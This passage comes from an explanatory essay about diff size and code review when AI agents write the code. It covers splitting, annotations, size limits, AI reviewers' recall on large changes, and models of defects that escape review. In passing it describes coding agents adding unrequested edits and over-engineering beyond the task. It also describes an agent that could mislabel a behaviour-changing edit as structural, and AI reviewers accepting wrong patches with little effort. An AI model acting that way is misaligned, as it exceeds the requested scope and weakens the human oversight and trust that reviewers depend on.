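The volume of AI-written code makes both problems worse. Zhong and colleagues cite reports from Google and Microsoft that AI generates about 30% of their new code, a share that has probably risen since. These figures don't measure how much of that code anyone reads. At a company that requires approval for every change, a shortage of reviewers' time would lead to hurried approvals rather than missing ones.

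Suppose a reviewer has five hours a week and reads 200 lines an hour. They can review 1,000 lines a week, or twenty pull requests of 50 lines each. If agents start sending forty, the reviewer has to skip half of them or read twice as fast. The same thing happens if agents still send only twenty but add 50 unrequested lines to each, and the reviewer can't skim those lines. Each 100-line diff is well under the usual 200-line limit, but together they take twice the time the reviewer has.

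## Do splitting, annotating and size limits help reviewers?

When reviewers are short of time, whoever submits the code can try to make each change easier to check. Common ways are to split it into separate pull requests, add notes for the reviewer, or keep it under a size limit.

### Splitting one change into two

The main experiment on splitting is *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, the arcade-game study by di Biase and colleagues. Reviewers raised fewer false alarms when the edits came in two pull requests instead of one, but they did not find more defects.

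Both groups of reviewers read the same code, so the experiment tests how changes are grouped, not how large they are. Deleting an unrequested edit gives the reviewer less to read, but moving it to a second pull request does not.

With only 28 participants, the result for defects is imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, ranges from a 26-percentage-point decrease in the share of defects found when changes are split to a 12-point increase. The result for false alarms is also uncertain. Its p-value is 0.03, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if splitting had no effect. But the researchers ran several statistical tests and chose not to adjust for the number of them. Adjusting for just the three tests on review comments would require a p-value below 0.017 under the strictest common method.

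Splitting may reduce false alarms by leading reviewers to look up related code before judging an edit, which screen recordings showed people with the split version doing more often. In the tangled group, reviewers who skipped that step raised three of the six false alarms, so a lack of context explains at most half of them. Those reviewers also accounted for eight of the 20 times that someone in the group found a defect. False alarms may matter more when an agent wrote the code, because the agent may change correct code in response to a mistaken complaint.

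Earlier studies were more favourable. According to di Biase and colleagues, Tao and Kim (2015) found that students did review tasks better when changes were separated, in about the same time. Barnett and colleagues (2015) tested a tool that separates changes automatically and found that separation was associated with better understanding. The arcade-game study found no difference in understanding, but the code change it used may have been too short to confuse anyone. None of these studies shows that splitting helps reviewers catch more defects.

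Splitting has a practical benefit even if it doesn't help reviewers catch more problems. If the online shop's agent puts its fix in one pull request and its check for orders of zero in another, the owner can merge the fix today and refuse the check. If the owner merges both and one causes trouble, the team can undo that one and keep the other. Splitting does add a pull request to the reviewer's queue.

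### Notes from the author

At Cisco, authors attached notes for the reviewer to about 15% of changes before the review began. Reviewers found almost no defects in those changes. Smart Bear's summary on AgileConnection gives two explanations. Authors may have spotted and fixed their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the notes may have lulled reviewers into confirming what the author said without asking whether it was a good idea.

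To choose between them, Cohen's team read a random sample of 300 annotated reviews. Many reviewers disputed the annotations or considered effects elsewhere in the code, so the team concluded that authors had already fixed the mistakes.

That evidence is relevant, but it shows only that many reviewers stayed alert. To show that authors had fixed their mistakes, the team would have needed the code from before the authors wrote their notes. Careful programmers may also be more likely to write notes, in which case their changes would have had fewer defects anyway. And because the Cisco data include only the defects that reviewers found, a low count could mean either clean code or an inattentive reviewer. Researchers could settle this by planting defects and giving notes to a random half of the reviewers.

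The favourable explanation is weaker when an agent writes the notes. Explaining each edit forces a person to look at the code again, but an agent can do that without writing anything for the reviewer. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to instructing its Claude models, recommends asking most of them to check their work before finishing and says this reliably catches errors. An agent can also write a fluent note on every line in seconds, so the notes are little evidence that it checked anything, and they could still make the reviewer less careful.

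Suppose the shop's agent writes "reject invalid totals" beside its check for orders of zero or less. A reviewer can confirm that the code does this without asking whether zero is invalid. The note repeats the mistaken assumption behind the code. A more useful note would be "Not requested. Orders of zero used to cost 5 euros to ship and now cause an error." This marks the edit as separate from the requested fix and describes a change in behaviour that the reviewer can judge. A tool that runs the old and new code on the same inputs could supply the description of the change, so the reviewer wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

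Notes can also direct reviewers' attention without any claim that the code is correct. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, suggests that people submitting complicated changes point out where to start reading. Reviewers can miss more in the files they reach last, so an agent could point them first to the edit it was asked to make.

### Rules about size, disclosure and responsibility

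Most rules about size are advice. Google tells its engineers that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large, though reviewers may reject a change for its size alone. Google also considers the number of files, so 200 lines might be acceptable in one file but would usually be too much across 50. Chromium suggests staying under 500 lines, including tests. Neither guide cites a study for its numbers.

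Programmers seem willing to review more than this. Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) surveyed 75 of them for *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*, and the median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines. However, people may accept a change that is too long for them to check well.

Rules written for AI contributions are mostly about disclosure and responsibility. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, found such rules in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects that met their activity criteria. A larger study by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* covers 281 policies, 245 of them from the top 2,000 projects. In both studies, the researchers found a policy in only about one in eight popular projects.

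Of the 281 policies, 83% permit or encourage AI-written code and 15% forbid it. But the balance depends on the sample. *You can contribute if you* (2026) reports that 36% of the projects on a list compiled by volunteers prohibit any use of AI.

About two thirds of the 281 policies require close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code. About 49% require contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 43% make the human contributor accountable for the result. Policies are stricter about conversation than about code, and 28% forbid AI-written comments and discussion. This could rule out an agent's notes even where its code is allowed.

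Hora and colleagues also list ten measures that projects take against low-quality AI contributions, such as closing pull requests with little or no review and banning users. None of them limits the number of lines. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building websites, complain in their policy about 1,000-line AI-generated pull requests with features nobody asked for, but their remedy is to require approval before anyone starts on a significant change. The maintainers of Godot, a game engine, presume that code under 15 lines is trivial. This threshold helps define the "substantial" code their AI policy covers, but it doesn't cap the size of a contribution.

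A reviewer can learn from a disclosure that an AI helped, but not which edits the task required. Rules that make contributors responsible for their code may do more to discourage unrequested edits. The Docusaurus project says contributors should be able to explain every line they submit, so a contributor who follows the rule has to read the agent's extra lines before a reviewer does. But maintainers can't easily tell whether a contributor has read them.

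The Kilo Code project, which develops a coding agent, limits the number of pull requests instead, generally allowing each contributor three open at a time. This keeps reviewers from getting too many at once, but it could encourage someone with six small fixes to combine them into three larger changes. A line limit, by contrast, encourages more and smaller pull requests.

### Telling the agent to change less

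Instructions to the agent can prevent unrequested edits that someone would otherwise have to review. Anthropic's guide says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files and add unrequested flexibility. It offers a sample instruction that begins "Avoid over-engineering" and limits the model to changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". The instruction also says that a bug fix doesn't require tidying the surrounding code and that the model should not add checks for situations that can't happen.

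In the shop example, this would rule out the rename and the move. It might not stop the check for orders of zero or less, because an agent that thinks such orders are errors could consider the check clearly necessary.

Zhu and colleagues found that adding one sentence of instruction made repairs smaller in all 50 model settings they tested, so such instructions can work. Opus 4.6 was among the models that over-edited least in their test, which seems at odds with Anthropic's warning. The difference may come from the tasks, since a ten-line function gives a model little room to create files or add options. The problem probably persists in newer models, since Anthropic's guide refers users of Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 to separate advice on scope.

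At the same time, Anthropic is moving away from fixed rules, which had sometimes been wrong for the task or contradicted what the user wanted. According to its *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), the company removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for models such as Opus 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. For example, it replaced a rule against writing comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code.

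The post gives no figures for diff size. An evaluation that checks only whether the code works would not detect it if agents began making more unrequested edits, so a team that relies on the model's judgement should measure such edits separately.

### How a line limit can fail

An author can meet a line limit by cutting a change into pieces that make sense only together. If one pull request contains a function and the next calls it with swapped arguments, like those in the jEdit experiment, each diff looks correct on its own. The reviewer of the second has to open or remember the first to see the mistake.

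Where the author splits a change therefore matters. Google's guide uses the example of adding multiplication and division to a calculator, where each operation requires code in four layers, from the button down to the stored data. Suppose each piece of code depends only on the layers next to it, so that each operation has three connections between layers. With one pull request per operation, the reviewer sees both sides of every connection in the same diff. Making one pull request per layer halves the length of each but splits every connection across two diffs. Google's guide presents both ways of splitting as useful, but splitting by operation makes it easier to check that the pieces fit together.

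Line limits also reward dense code. Someone writing the shop's shipping function from scratch could replace the four lines with one:

```
def shipping_cost(total): return 5 * (total < 50)
```

This works because Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0. The function is a quarter of the length, but a reader has to know this and work out the multiplication. Developers in an earlier experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when code was complex, so shortening code this way could make review worse.

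If a size limit includes tests, leaving them out is the easiest way to meet it. Chromium makes an exception for this reason, saying that 200 lines of code with 600 lines of tests might be fine, while 400 lines with 200 lines of tests may not be tested enough. A strict 500-line limit would reject both changes but accept either one without its tests. Google asks authors to keep related tests in the same change and says that "small" refers to focus, not simply to the number of lines.

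A size limit can also postpone cleanup that the task needs. Suppose the shop's basket page has its own copy of the free-shipping rule, with the same mistake. The best fix might be to make both places use one shared function, which takes more lines than correcting the comparison at checkout. An agent trying to keep its diff short may correct only the checkout, and customers would still see the wrong message in their basket. Strict instructions to the agent carry the same risk, because if every task excludes cleanup, nobody does any until someone makes it a separate task.

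### Lines, files or purposes?

A team could limit the number of lines, files or distinct purposes in a change. The table applies one limit of each kind to four invented changes.

| Change | Lines | Files | Purposes | At most 200 lines? | At most 10 files? | One purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's fix with tidying | 12 | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Renaming a function everywhere | 80 | 40 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
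| Small fix with thorough tests | 320 | 2 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large new feature | 900 | 8 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the purpose rule stops the shop's tidied fix, which includes unrequested edits and crashes on gift-card orders. But that rule allows the 900-line feature, which a line limit would stop. The jEdit results suggest that reviewers would miss a lot in a change that long.

The file limit does worst here because it blocks a rename that a tool could check but allows a large feature that touches eight files. Google's testing blog notes that some refactorings have to touch dozens of files, and that a change can be focused even when it can't be small. The number of files is still a useful warning when the request was narrow. If the owner asked for a fix to the shipping charge and the agent edited nine files, the edits probably need explaining.

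A pull request's purposes are harder to count than its lines, because a description such as "improve the checkout" could cover almost anything. As a simpler test, the programmer Kent Beck proposes in *Structure & Behavior PRs* that each pull request should change either the structure of the code or its behaviour, never both, and carry a label saying which. He expects pull requests to become smaller as a result and reviewers to approve the structural ones quickly.

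Quick approval is safe only if the label is right. If the shop's agent puts its check for orders of zero in a pull request labelled as structural, reviewers will probably give the least attention to the edit that causes the crash. Automatic tests can catch some wrong labels, but the shop's three tests would have missed this one. Most reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey would not accept an AI's refactor without further explanation, which is reasonable given this risk.

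Agents make the purpose rule easier to apply in one way, because they usually start from a written request. A reviewer can compare each edit with that request and ask the agent to remove or justify anything that doesn't follow from it. An unexpectedly high line count can also prompt this check. An owner who expected a two-line fix and received twelve lines has a reason to ask about the other ten, even though twelve lines is far below any limit in use.

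## Does diff size matter when an AI system does the reviewing?

The case for small diffs rests mostly on the limits of human attention. An AI reviewer has no backlog, doesn't lose interest by the last file and costs a few dollars per review. If it reads line 500 of a diff as carefully as line 5, unrequested edits don't make problems harder for it to spot, and a team could ignore diff size unless an extra edit breaks something. AI reviewers have also improved quickly. On a set of 1,000 open-source pull requests with known bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 found 48% of the bugs in February 2026, and Claude Opus 5 found 72% in July.

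### Do AI reviewers miss more in larger changes?

Those figures come from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which also measured whether diff size makes a difference. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a benchmark called CRBugBench from bugs that people had found in real projects, half before the change was merged and half afterwards. For each bug, the AI reviewers received the change that introduced it and the rest of the codebase, but weren't told there was a bug. A reviewer succeeded if one of its top five findings described the bug.

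AI reviewers were less likely to find the bug in a larger diff. After the researchers controlled for the kind of change, the severity of the bug and other factors, the odds of finding it fell by about 41% for each standard deviation increase in diff size, measured on a logarithmic scale. At that rate, a reviewer that finds 72% of bugs at one size would find about 60% in diffs one standard deviation larger. Each additional kind of edit in a diff, such as source code, tests or settings, lowered the odds by about a further 20%.

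These are correlations, and larger changes may be harder to review in ways the researchers didn't measure. Each task also has only one known bug. A large change probably contains others, and most of the models reported only two or three findings per review, so some may have reported a different real bug and received no credit.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox. Each model found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. All eight did worse on changes to more than five files, though for one of them the difference could be due to chance. The number of changed lines was only weakly associated with how many models found a flaw.

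The models had more trouble finding flaws that span several files, as people in the jEdit experiment did with delocalized defects. In changes to two to five files, the models found 76.5% of single-file flaws and 55.1% of flaws that involve more than one file. In changes to six or more files, they found 59.0% of single-file flaws. Comparing the two single-file rates comes closest to isolating the effect of size, although the projects and the kinds of flaw also varied.

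AI reviewers rarely skip the relevant code, as the objection says, but reading every line is not enough. On CRBugBench, they opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs but described the bug correctly in only 56.2%. In 68% of the misses in the security tests, the reviewer reported a problem in the right file but explained it incorrectly. AI reviewers also missed more problems in changes meant to fix bugs, perhaps because they concentrated on whether the fix worked. With the shop's second diff, such a reviewer could confirm the free-shipping fix and miss the gift-card crash.

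A team can pay for more review effort on large changes. Raising the effort setting of one small model from low to maximum increased the share of CRBugBench bugs it found from about 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. Adding more models as reviewers has limited benefit, because they tend to miss the same things. All eight models missed 23 of the 265 security flaws, while the expected number would have been less than one if their misses were independent. The scoring criteria for some of those 23 flaws may have been too strict.

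### More findings don't mean a larger share found

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a tool that sends more AI agents to larger changes. At Anthropic, the tool found something in 84% of pull requests over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 findings, and in 31% of those under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5.

A large change usually has more defects to find, so this does not necessarily mean better performance on large changes. The table combines Anthropic's averages with invented defect counts and assumes that every finding is a real defect.

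| Pull request | Findings | Defects present | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 lines | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,500 lines, mostly new logic | 7.5 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,500 lines, mostly moved code | 7.5 | 10 | 75% |

The same 7.5 findings could mean that the tool does much worse or much better on large changes. Findings per line would not show which is true either, for the same reason they didn't at Cisco.

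Developers of these tools sometimes report "recall", which normally means the same as review effectiveness. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) instead uses the word for the share of adopted suggestions that came from the company's review bot, so a bug that neither the bot nor a person noticed doesn't affect the score.

Neither benchmark measured false alarms by diff size, so it is also unclear whether they become more common as diffs grow. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect, though they may have ignored others that were wrong without marking them.

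Even if an AI reviewer is equally accurate at every diff size, a higher proportion of its complaints about small changes could be false alarms, because small changes probably contain defects less often. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on short functions. If 10% of the functions had a defect, about 35% of the reviewers' rejections would be of correct code, compared with about 12% if 30% had a defect. These are the more favourable of the study's two estimates, but both follow the same pattern.

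### Wrong patches that pass their tests

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, November 2026) tested whether AI reviewers can catch mistakes that ordinary tests miss. The study used 90 patches (proposed fixes) that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework, and that had all passed the benchmark's usual tests. Using stronger tests and a later check of the labels, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

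Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, producing 810 reviews. The models could read the codebase and run their own tests, but they had no internet access and could not see the official fix.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
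| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. If one patch in six is wrong, 83% are correct without any reviewer, and 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort would be correct.

An AI reviewer that doesn't tire can still do too little work. At low effort, Opus accepted 18 patches without using its separate reasoning step, and six of those were wrong.

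Many of the apparent misses may be disagreements about what the task required. A Claude model judged that the original request clearly called for the tested behaviour in only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and that it didn't in 32. At high effort, Opus accepted one of those six. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer had described the defect in its comments. A person would have to decide whether those defects mattered.

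The study has conflicts of interest. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that puts every change through an AI review, and Zhang is a member of the project. Wang declared no competing interests. The results don't favor such tools, and the researchers registered their plan for the Opus tests in advance. A larger concern is that Opus 5.5, one of the models tested, drafted the paper and judged what the requests required, and no person validated those judgments. The study covers only one project and didn't vary diff size, so it can't show whether the reviewers would have caught more in shorter patches.

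### Why OpenAI prefers fewer, better comments

OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every pull request inside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, which here means the share of comments that are correct. Their reason is that people stop using a slow or noisy tool. They want comments with a high expected value, which they calculate as

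P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose it takes a developer 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour is then worth making if it has at least a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste ten hours, a 2.5% chance is enough. A comment about a naming problem that would waste five minutes gains nothing even if it is certainly right, because checking it takes just as long. The formula therefore favours reporting severe problems even at low confidence and leaving out most minor ones.

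When GPT-5 reviewed code by looking only at the diff, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. So an AI reviewer, like a human one, may need to read much more than the diff.

An AI reviewer can also catch more bugs by reporting more possible problems, but someone then has to check them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, notes that a model can usually raise its ratings for catching bugs by writing long critiques that cover many points. In the security tests, a more thorough Anthropic system found 81.5% of the flaws, compared with 73.8% for Opus 5.5 alone on the same tasks. It also reported 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5.5 alone.

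When a reviewer favours precision, a team can conclude little from a lack of comments. OpenAI's reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by the company's Codex agent. The code in the other 64% may have been sound, or the reviewer may have missed a problem or left one out because its confidence was too low. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

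The comments were often useful. Authors changed the code after 46% of the comments on Codex's pull requests and 53% of those on people's. But when the researchers gave the reviewer less computation, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. Saving money on review may therefore do more harm where agents write most of the code.

### Suggestions that make the code longer

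AI reviewers often suggest edits as well as pointing out problems. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 16.6% of the edits suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5% of those suggested by human reviewers. AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions, so developers still adopted roughly 14,600 from AI and 14,500 from people. The AI reviewers' low adoption rate mostly reflects how many suggestions developers had to sort through.

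The researchers also examined 383 AI suggestions that developers answered but did not adopt. About 29% were incorrect and 16% were unnecessary. In another 24%, the developer made a different fix, so the AI may have identified a real problem.

The AI suggestions that developers adopted added an average of 0.24 lines of code each, compared with 0.09 for people's suggestions. They also slightly increased the code's cyclomatic complexity, whereas people's suggestions slightly reduced it. The increase in length is small, about 24 lines per hundred adopted AI suggestions, and may partly reflect differences between projects. But a suggestion that goes beyond the original task is an unrequested edit, and a team that applies such suggestions automatically could end up with a longer diff than it sent for review.

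### What can tests and proofs replace?

A test works equally well on a diff of any length, but it only checks the cases it includes. The stronger tests that the Django study relied on rejected about 20% of the leading agents' patches that had passed the usual tests, though some of these stronger tests may require more than was requested.

A computer-checked proof can cover every possible input. For the online shop, the property to prove could be that, for every order total above zero, shipping is free at 50 euros or more and costs 5 euros below that. A program could then verify a proof that the code has this property, whether the diff is two lines long or two thousand. But both of the shop's diffs have it, including the one that crashes on gift-card orders, because the property doesn't cover a total of zero.

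A better property would be that the new program gives the same result as the old one for every order, except that shipping is now free at exactly 50 euros. The tidied version fails this, even if nobody thought about gift cards. The property also covers the rename and the move, so nobody has to compare the old and new text of the function. For a small fix, checking this property nearly replaces reading the diff as a way to catch unrequested changes in behaviour.

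Somebody still has to decide what counts as a "result". If it means only the amount charged, the proof would not rule out an edit that saves customers' addresses to a file or makes the checkout very slow. A proof about the shipping function doesn't cover edits to the refund rules. A new feature has no old behaviour to compare with, and the description of what the program should do may be long and hard to check.

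With good proofs, a reviewer's work depends more on the number of changes in behaviour than on the number of changed lines. Renaming a variable in forty places adds nothing to the property, but the shop's check for orders of zero would need its own exception, which someone would have to read and approve.

### What would people still need to read?

*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people supervise reviewing agents and keep control of the important decisions instead of inspecting all the code themselves. Anthropic already leaves approval to a person. Under such an arrangement, people would approve what a change is meant to do, audit a sample of the code and settle disputed findings.

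To approve the intent of a change, a person could read a short list of what the program will do differently. If the list is complete, the length of the diff matters little. But an AI reviewer can be misled about what the code does. In one CRBugBench task, every model accepted a faulty condition because the code's comments and the pull request's description described it as correct. People who rely on an AI's list may therefore approve behaviour the code doesn't have. AI reviewers also rarely ask what a change is for, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that 31% of people's review comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it.

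Diff size matters more for audits, because the auditor reads whole changes. Suppose an auditor can read 1,000 lines a week and 10% of approved changes contain a defect that the auditor would recognise. If changes average 50 lines, the auditor reads 20 and has an 88% chance of finding at least one defect. If unrequested edits double the average to 100 lines, the auditor reads 10 and the chance falls to 65%. Mechanical edits that the auditor can skim would reduce the chance by less.

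Someone settling a disputed finding can start at the line the AI reviewer pointed to, so the rest of the diff may not matter, though this is less true of problems that span several files. AI findings can also draw reviewers' attention to the wrong places. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled experiment in which AI-written reviews helped expert developers find more minor problems but not more serious ones, and saved them no time.

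Human reviewers still catch some bugs that AI reviewers miss. On CRBugBench, human reviewers and Opus 5 together would find 82% of the bugs, compared with 72% for Opus 5 alone. Humans are credited with finding 50% of the bugs only because the researchers took half of the bugs from human reviews, so the combined figure is a rough guide. Human reviewers were better at catching maintainability problems, while AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

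Yang and colleagues conclude that teams should skip human review only for narrow, low-stakes changes. Keeping diffs small and on one subject would let more changes qualify as narrow, but line count is a poor measure of the stakes. Anthropic describes a routine-looking one-line change that would have broken authentication for one of its services. Anthropic's AI reviewer caught the problem, and the engineer said they would have missed it.

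## Does a small diff matter for correctness, or mainly for oversight?

Suppose a checker could read any change instantly, at no cost, and find every fault, including faults that depend on knowing what the shop's owner wants. An agent submits two versions of the free-shipping fix, one that changes two lines and one that changes two hundred. If the checker approves both, would anyone still prefer the shorter one?

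No human or AI reviewer comes close to this standard, but imagining one helps separate the reasons for wanting small diffs. Someone who wants them only because people struggle to check long ones would no longer have a reason. Someone who thinks extra edits cause faults would expect the checker to send the longer version back more often. Someone who thinks a change should do one thing would still question the other 198 lines.

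### Three answers

One argument that small diffs matter only for oversight is that many changed lines can't break anything. When a reliable tool renames a variable in forty places, the program behaves as it did before. Larger changes tend to have more faults, but this may be because hard problems need more code and programmers make more mistakes on them. If so, cutting lines without making the problem easier would not reduce the number of faults.

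The case for a direct effect on correctness is that a small diff keeps more of the code that has already been tested by use. Customers have used the shop's checkout for months, so someone has probably noticed its worst mistakes. An agent that replaces a working line discards that evidence that it works, however sensible the new line looks. Zhu and colleagues add that small patches preserve undocumented design choices, such as accepting orders of zero euros in the shop. The gift-card crash would happen whether or not a person read the diff.

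On the remaining view, what matters is whether a change has a single clear purpose, and length is only a rough sign of that. A rename across forty files is long but does one thing, while the shop's diff does four things in twelve lines and crashes. Changes with several purposes are usually longer, so a line limit indirectly catches some of them.

As long as people review the code, though, a change's having a single purpose can't be all that matters. Each of the large jEdit changes had one main purpose, and reviewers still missed about 65% of the defects. In the arcade-game experiment, putting two purposes in separate pull requests didn't help reviewers find more defects.

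### Separating the two costs

The attention model can separate harm to oversight from harm to correctness. In the earlier example, a reviewer can take 100 looks at a 50-line fix. If new code has 20 defects per thousand lines, the fix has one defect on average. The reviewer misses it 14% of the time, so about 0.14 defects escape.

If the agent adds 150 flawless lines, 0.61 defects escape review. The extra lines broke nothing, so the increase comes entirely from weaker oversight. If the extra lines have defects at the same rate as the fix, the change has four defects and about 2.43 escape.

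The table shows how the result depends on the fault rate of the extra lines. The last column assumes a reviewer who looks at every line twice however long the diff is, as an AI reviewer might.

| Extra lines | Defects in the whole change | Escaped defects, 100 looks in total | Escaped defects, two looks per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 150 lines, flawless | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
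| 150 lines, 5 defects per 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| 150 lines, 20 defects per 1,000 | 4 | 2.43 | 0.54 |
| 150 lines, 40 defects per 1,000 | 7 | 4.25 | 0.95 |

The tireless reviewer still misses 14% of the defects in any change, so extra lines let more defects through only if they contain defects. The perfect checker would catch every defect in every row, but someone would have to fix the additional ones.

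The extra lines add defects and make the reviewer check less closely, and these two effects also multiply. When the extra lines are as faulty as the fix, 2.29 more defects escape than with the fix alone. Poorer checking of the original defect accounts for 0.47 of these. The three new defects would add only 0.41 if the reviewer checked them as closely as the short fix. The other 1.41 escape because the reviewer checks the larger change poorly. Even if the extra lines are only a quarter as faulty as the fix, new defects account for about half of the increase.

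Nobody seems to have measured how often agents' unrequested edits are faulty. The rate is probably close to zero for automated renames and much higher for new checks and fallbacks. Purushothaman and Perry analysed records of changes and defects and found that a one-line change has less than a 4% chance of introducing an error. The model's assumed rate of 20 defects per thousand lines, or 2% per line, is therefore at least plausible.

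### Do models fix more bugs when told to change less?

When Zhu and colleagues asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the share of repairs that passed all the tests rose from 81.5% to 83.7% on average. It rose in 40 of the 50 model settings. They also gave three models eight attempts at each of 100 tasks, and each model gained between three and four percentage points.

Smaller repairs may have caused this gain, since they leave less to get wrong. But the instruction also implies that most of the original code is right, so the model can look for a small mistake instead of rewriting the function. This could help even if the length of the repair had no effect. The implication is always true in this test, because the researchers planted faults in working functions, but in real code the rest of the function may be wrong too.

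The models whose repairs shrank most tended to improve most. Across the 50 settings, the published results give a correlation of about 0.6 between the fall in excess edit distance and the rise in passing repairs. A direct effect of size would produce this correlation, but the heaviest over-editors had also failed more tasks to begin with, so they had more room to improve. The trend also had exceptions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning nearly halved its excess but gained only one percentage point, while Kimi K2.5 without reasoning, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gained ten points with a reduction half as large.

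If size itself made the difference, stricter limits should produce more working repairs. Zhu and colleagues tried several instructions on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model.

| Added instruction | Mean excess edit distance | Repairs that passed, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 316 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 321 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 323 |
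| Stay within a three-line limit | 0.024 | 317 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 325 |

The three-line limit produced the smallest repairs but only one more success than no instruction. Telling the model to locate the bug before repairing it produced the most successes. These differences are a few tasks each and could be due to chance, but they fit the idea that finding the bug matters more than keeping the repair short.

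Tests on real bugs gave even less evidence that edit size affects correctness. The researchers trained a small model to make smaller edits and tested it on Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java programs. The average repair fell from about 52 edited tokens to 35, but the share of bugs fixed barely changed, from 7.4% to 7.0%. A larger model's share also changed little, from 14.9% to 14.5%. Both models fixed so few bugs that a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

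However, tests can miss harm from extra edits. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to repair a function that records processor usage. The original function wrote one record per line, while GPT-5.5's version collected the measurements and wrote them as a single list. This version passed the tests, but it could break another program that reads the file line by line. If repairs like this are common, the 2.3-point gain understates the benefit of asking for smaller edits.

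### Do larger changes cause more bugs later?

Project histories link larger changes to later bugs. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance* (Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, 2013) examined more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects to find features that predict which changes introduce bugs. In most of the projects, the researchers traced bugs back to earlier changes in the same way as the Mozilla study. Changes were riskier if they touched more files or added many lines relative to the length of the files. The paper cites an earlier study of a telephone switching system, by Mockus and Weiss, that linked the risk of a defect to the number of subsystems a change touched.

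Task difficulty could explain this link. Kamei and colleagues controlled for factors such as the programmer's experience and the history of the files, but not for how hard the task was. Unrequested edits make a diff longer without making the requested task harder, so if difficulty explains the whole correlation, removing those edits would prevent no bugs.

The researchers also recorded only whether a change introduced a bug, not how many. A longer change is more likely to contain at least one, even if every line is equally risky. At 20 randomly placed defects per thousand lines, a 50-line change has a 63% chance of containing a defect and a 200-line change has a 98% chance. If a programmer splits the 200 lines into four equal pull requests, each has a 63% chance, but the four together still contain four defects on average. So even if the link is causal, it is a reason to write fewer lines,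 but little reason to expect that splitting the same lines would prevent bugs.

When Kamei and colleagues measured risk per changed line, changes that touched more files looked safer in the commercial projects. Their measure counted a change with five bugs the same as a change with one, so dividing by length made long changes look safer, much as it lowered defect density in the Cisco chart. The result therefore doesn't show that big changes are better written.

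Dividing by size can also exaggerate the danger of changing code. Nagappan and Ball (2005), in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density*, studied 2,465 compiled components of Windows Server 2003. They measured churn, the amount of code that programmers added or changed between two versions. Eight relative measures, such as churn divided by the component's length, together explained 81% of the variation in defects per thousand lines, compared with only 5% for absolute totals.

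The best single predictor was churned lines divided by total lines. But the defect figure is also divided by total lines, and a shared divisor can create a correlation by itself. The average number of lines per change, the measure closest to diff size, had the weakest correlation of the eight, at 0.26.

Many small changes in a row can be a warning sign as well. Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues found in *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors* that bursts of repeated changes to a component of Windows Vista predicted defects better than churn did. In another project, Graves, Karr and colleagues found that a module's length didn't help predict its future faults once they knew how many times programmers had changed it. Rahman and colleagues found more latent bugs in very small pull requests than in those with about ten files.

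Code that already has problems needs more repairs, so the small changes may not have caused these defects. But we would also expect repeated small repairs if each one fixed a symptom without fixing the cause.

### When is the smallest fix the wrong one?

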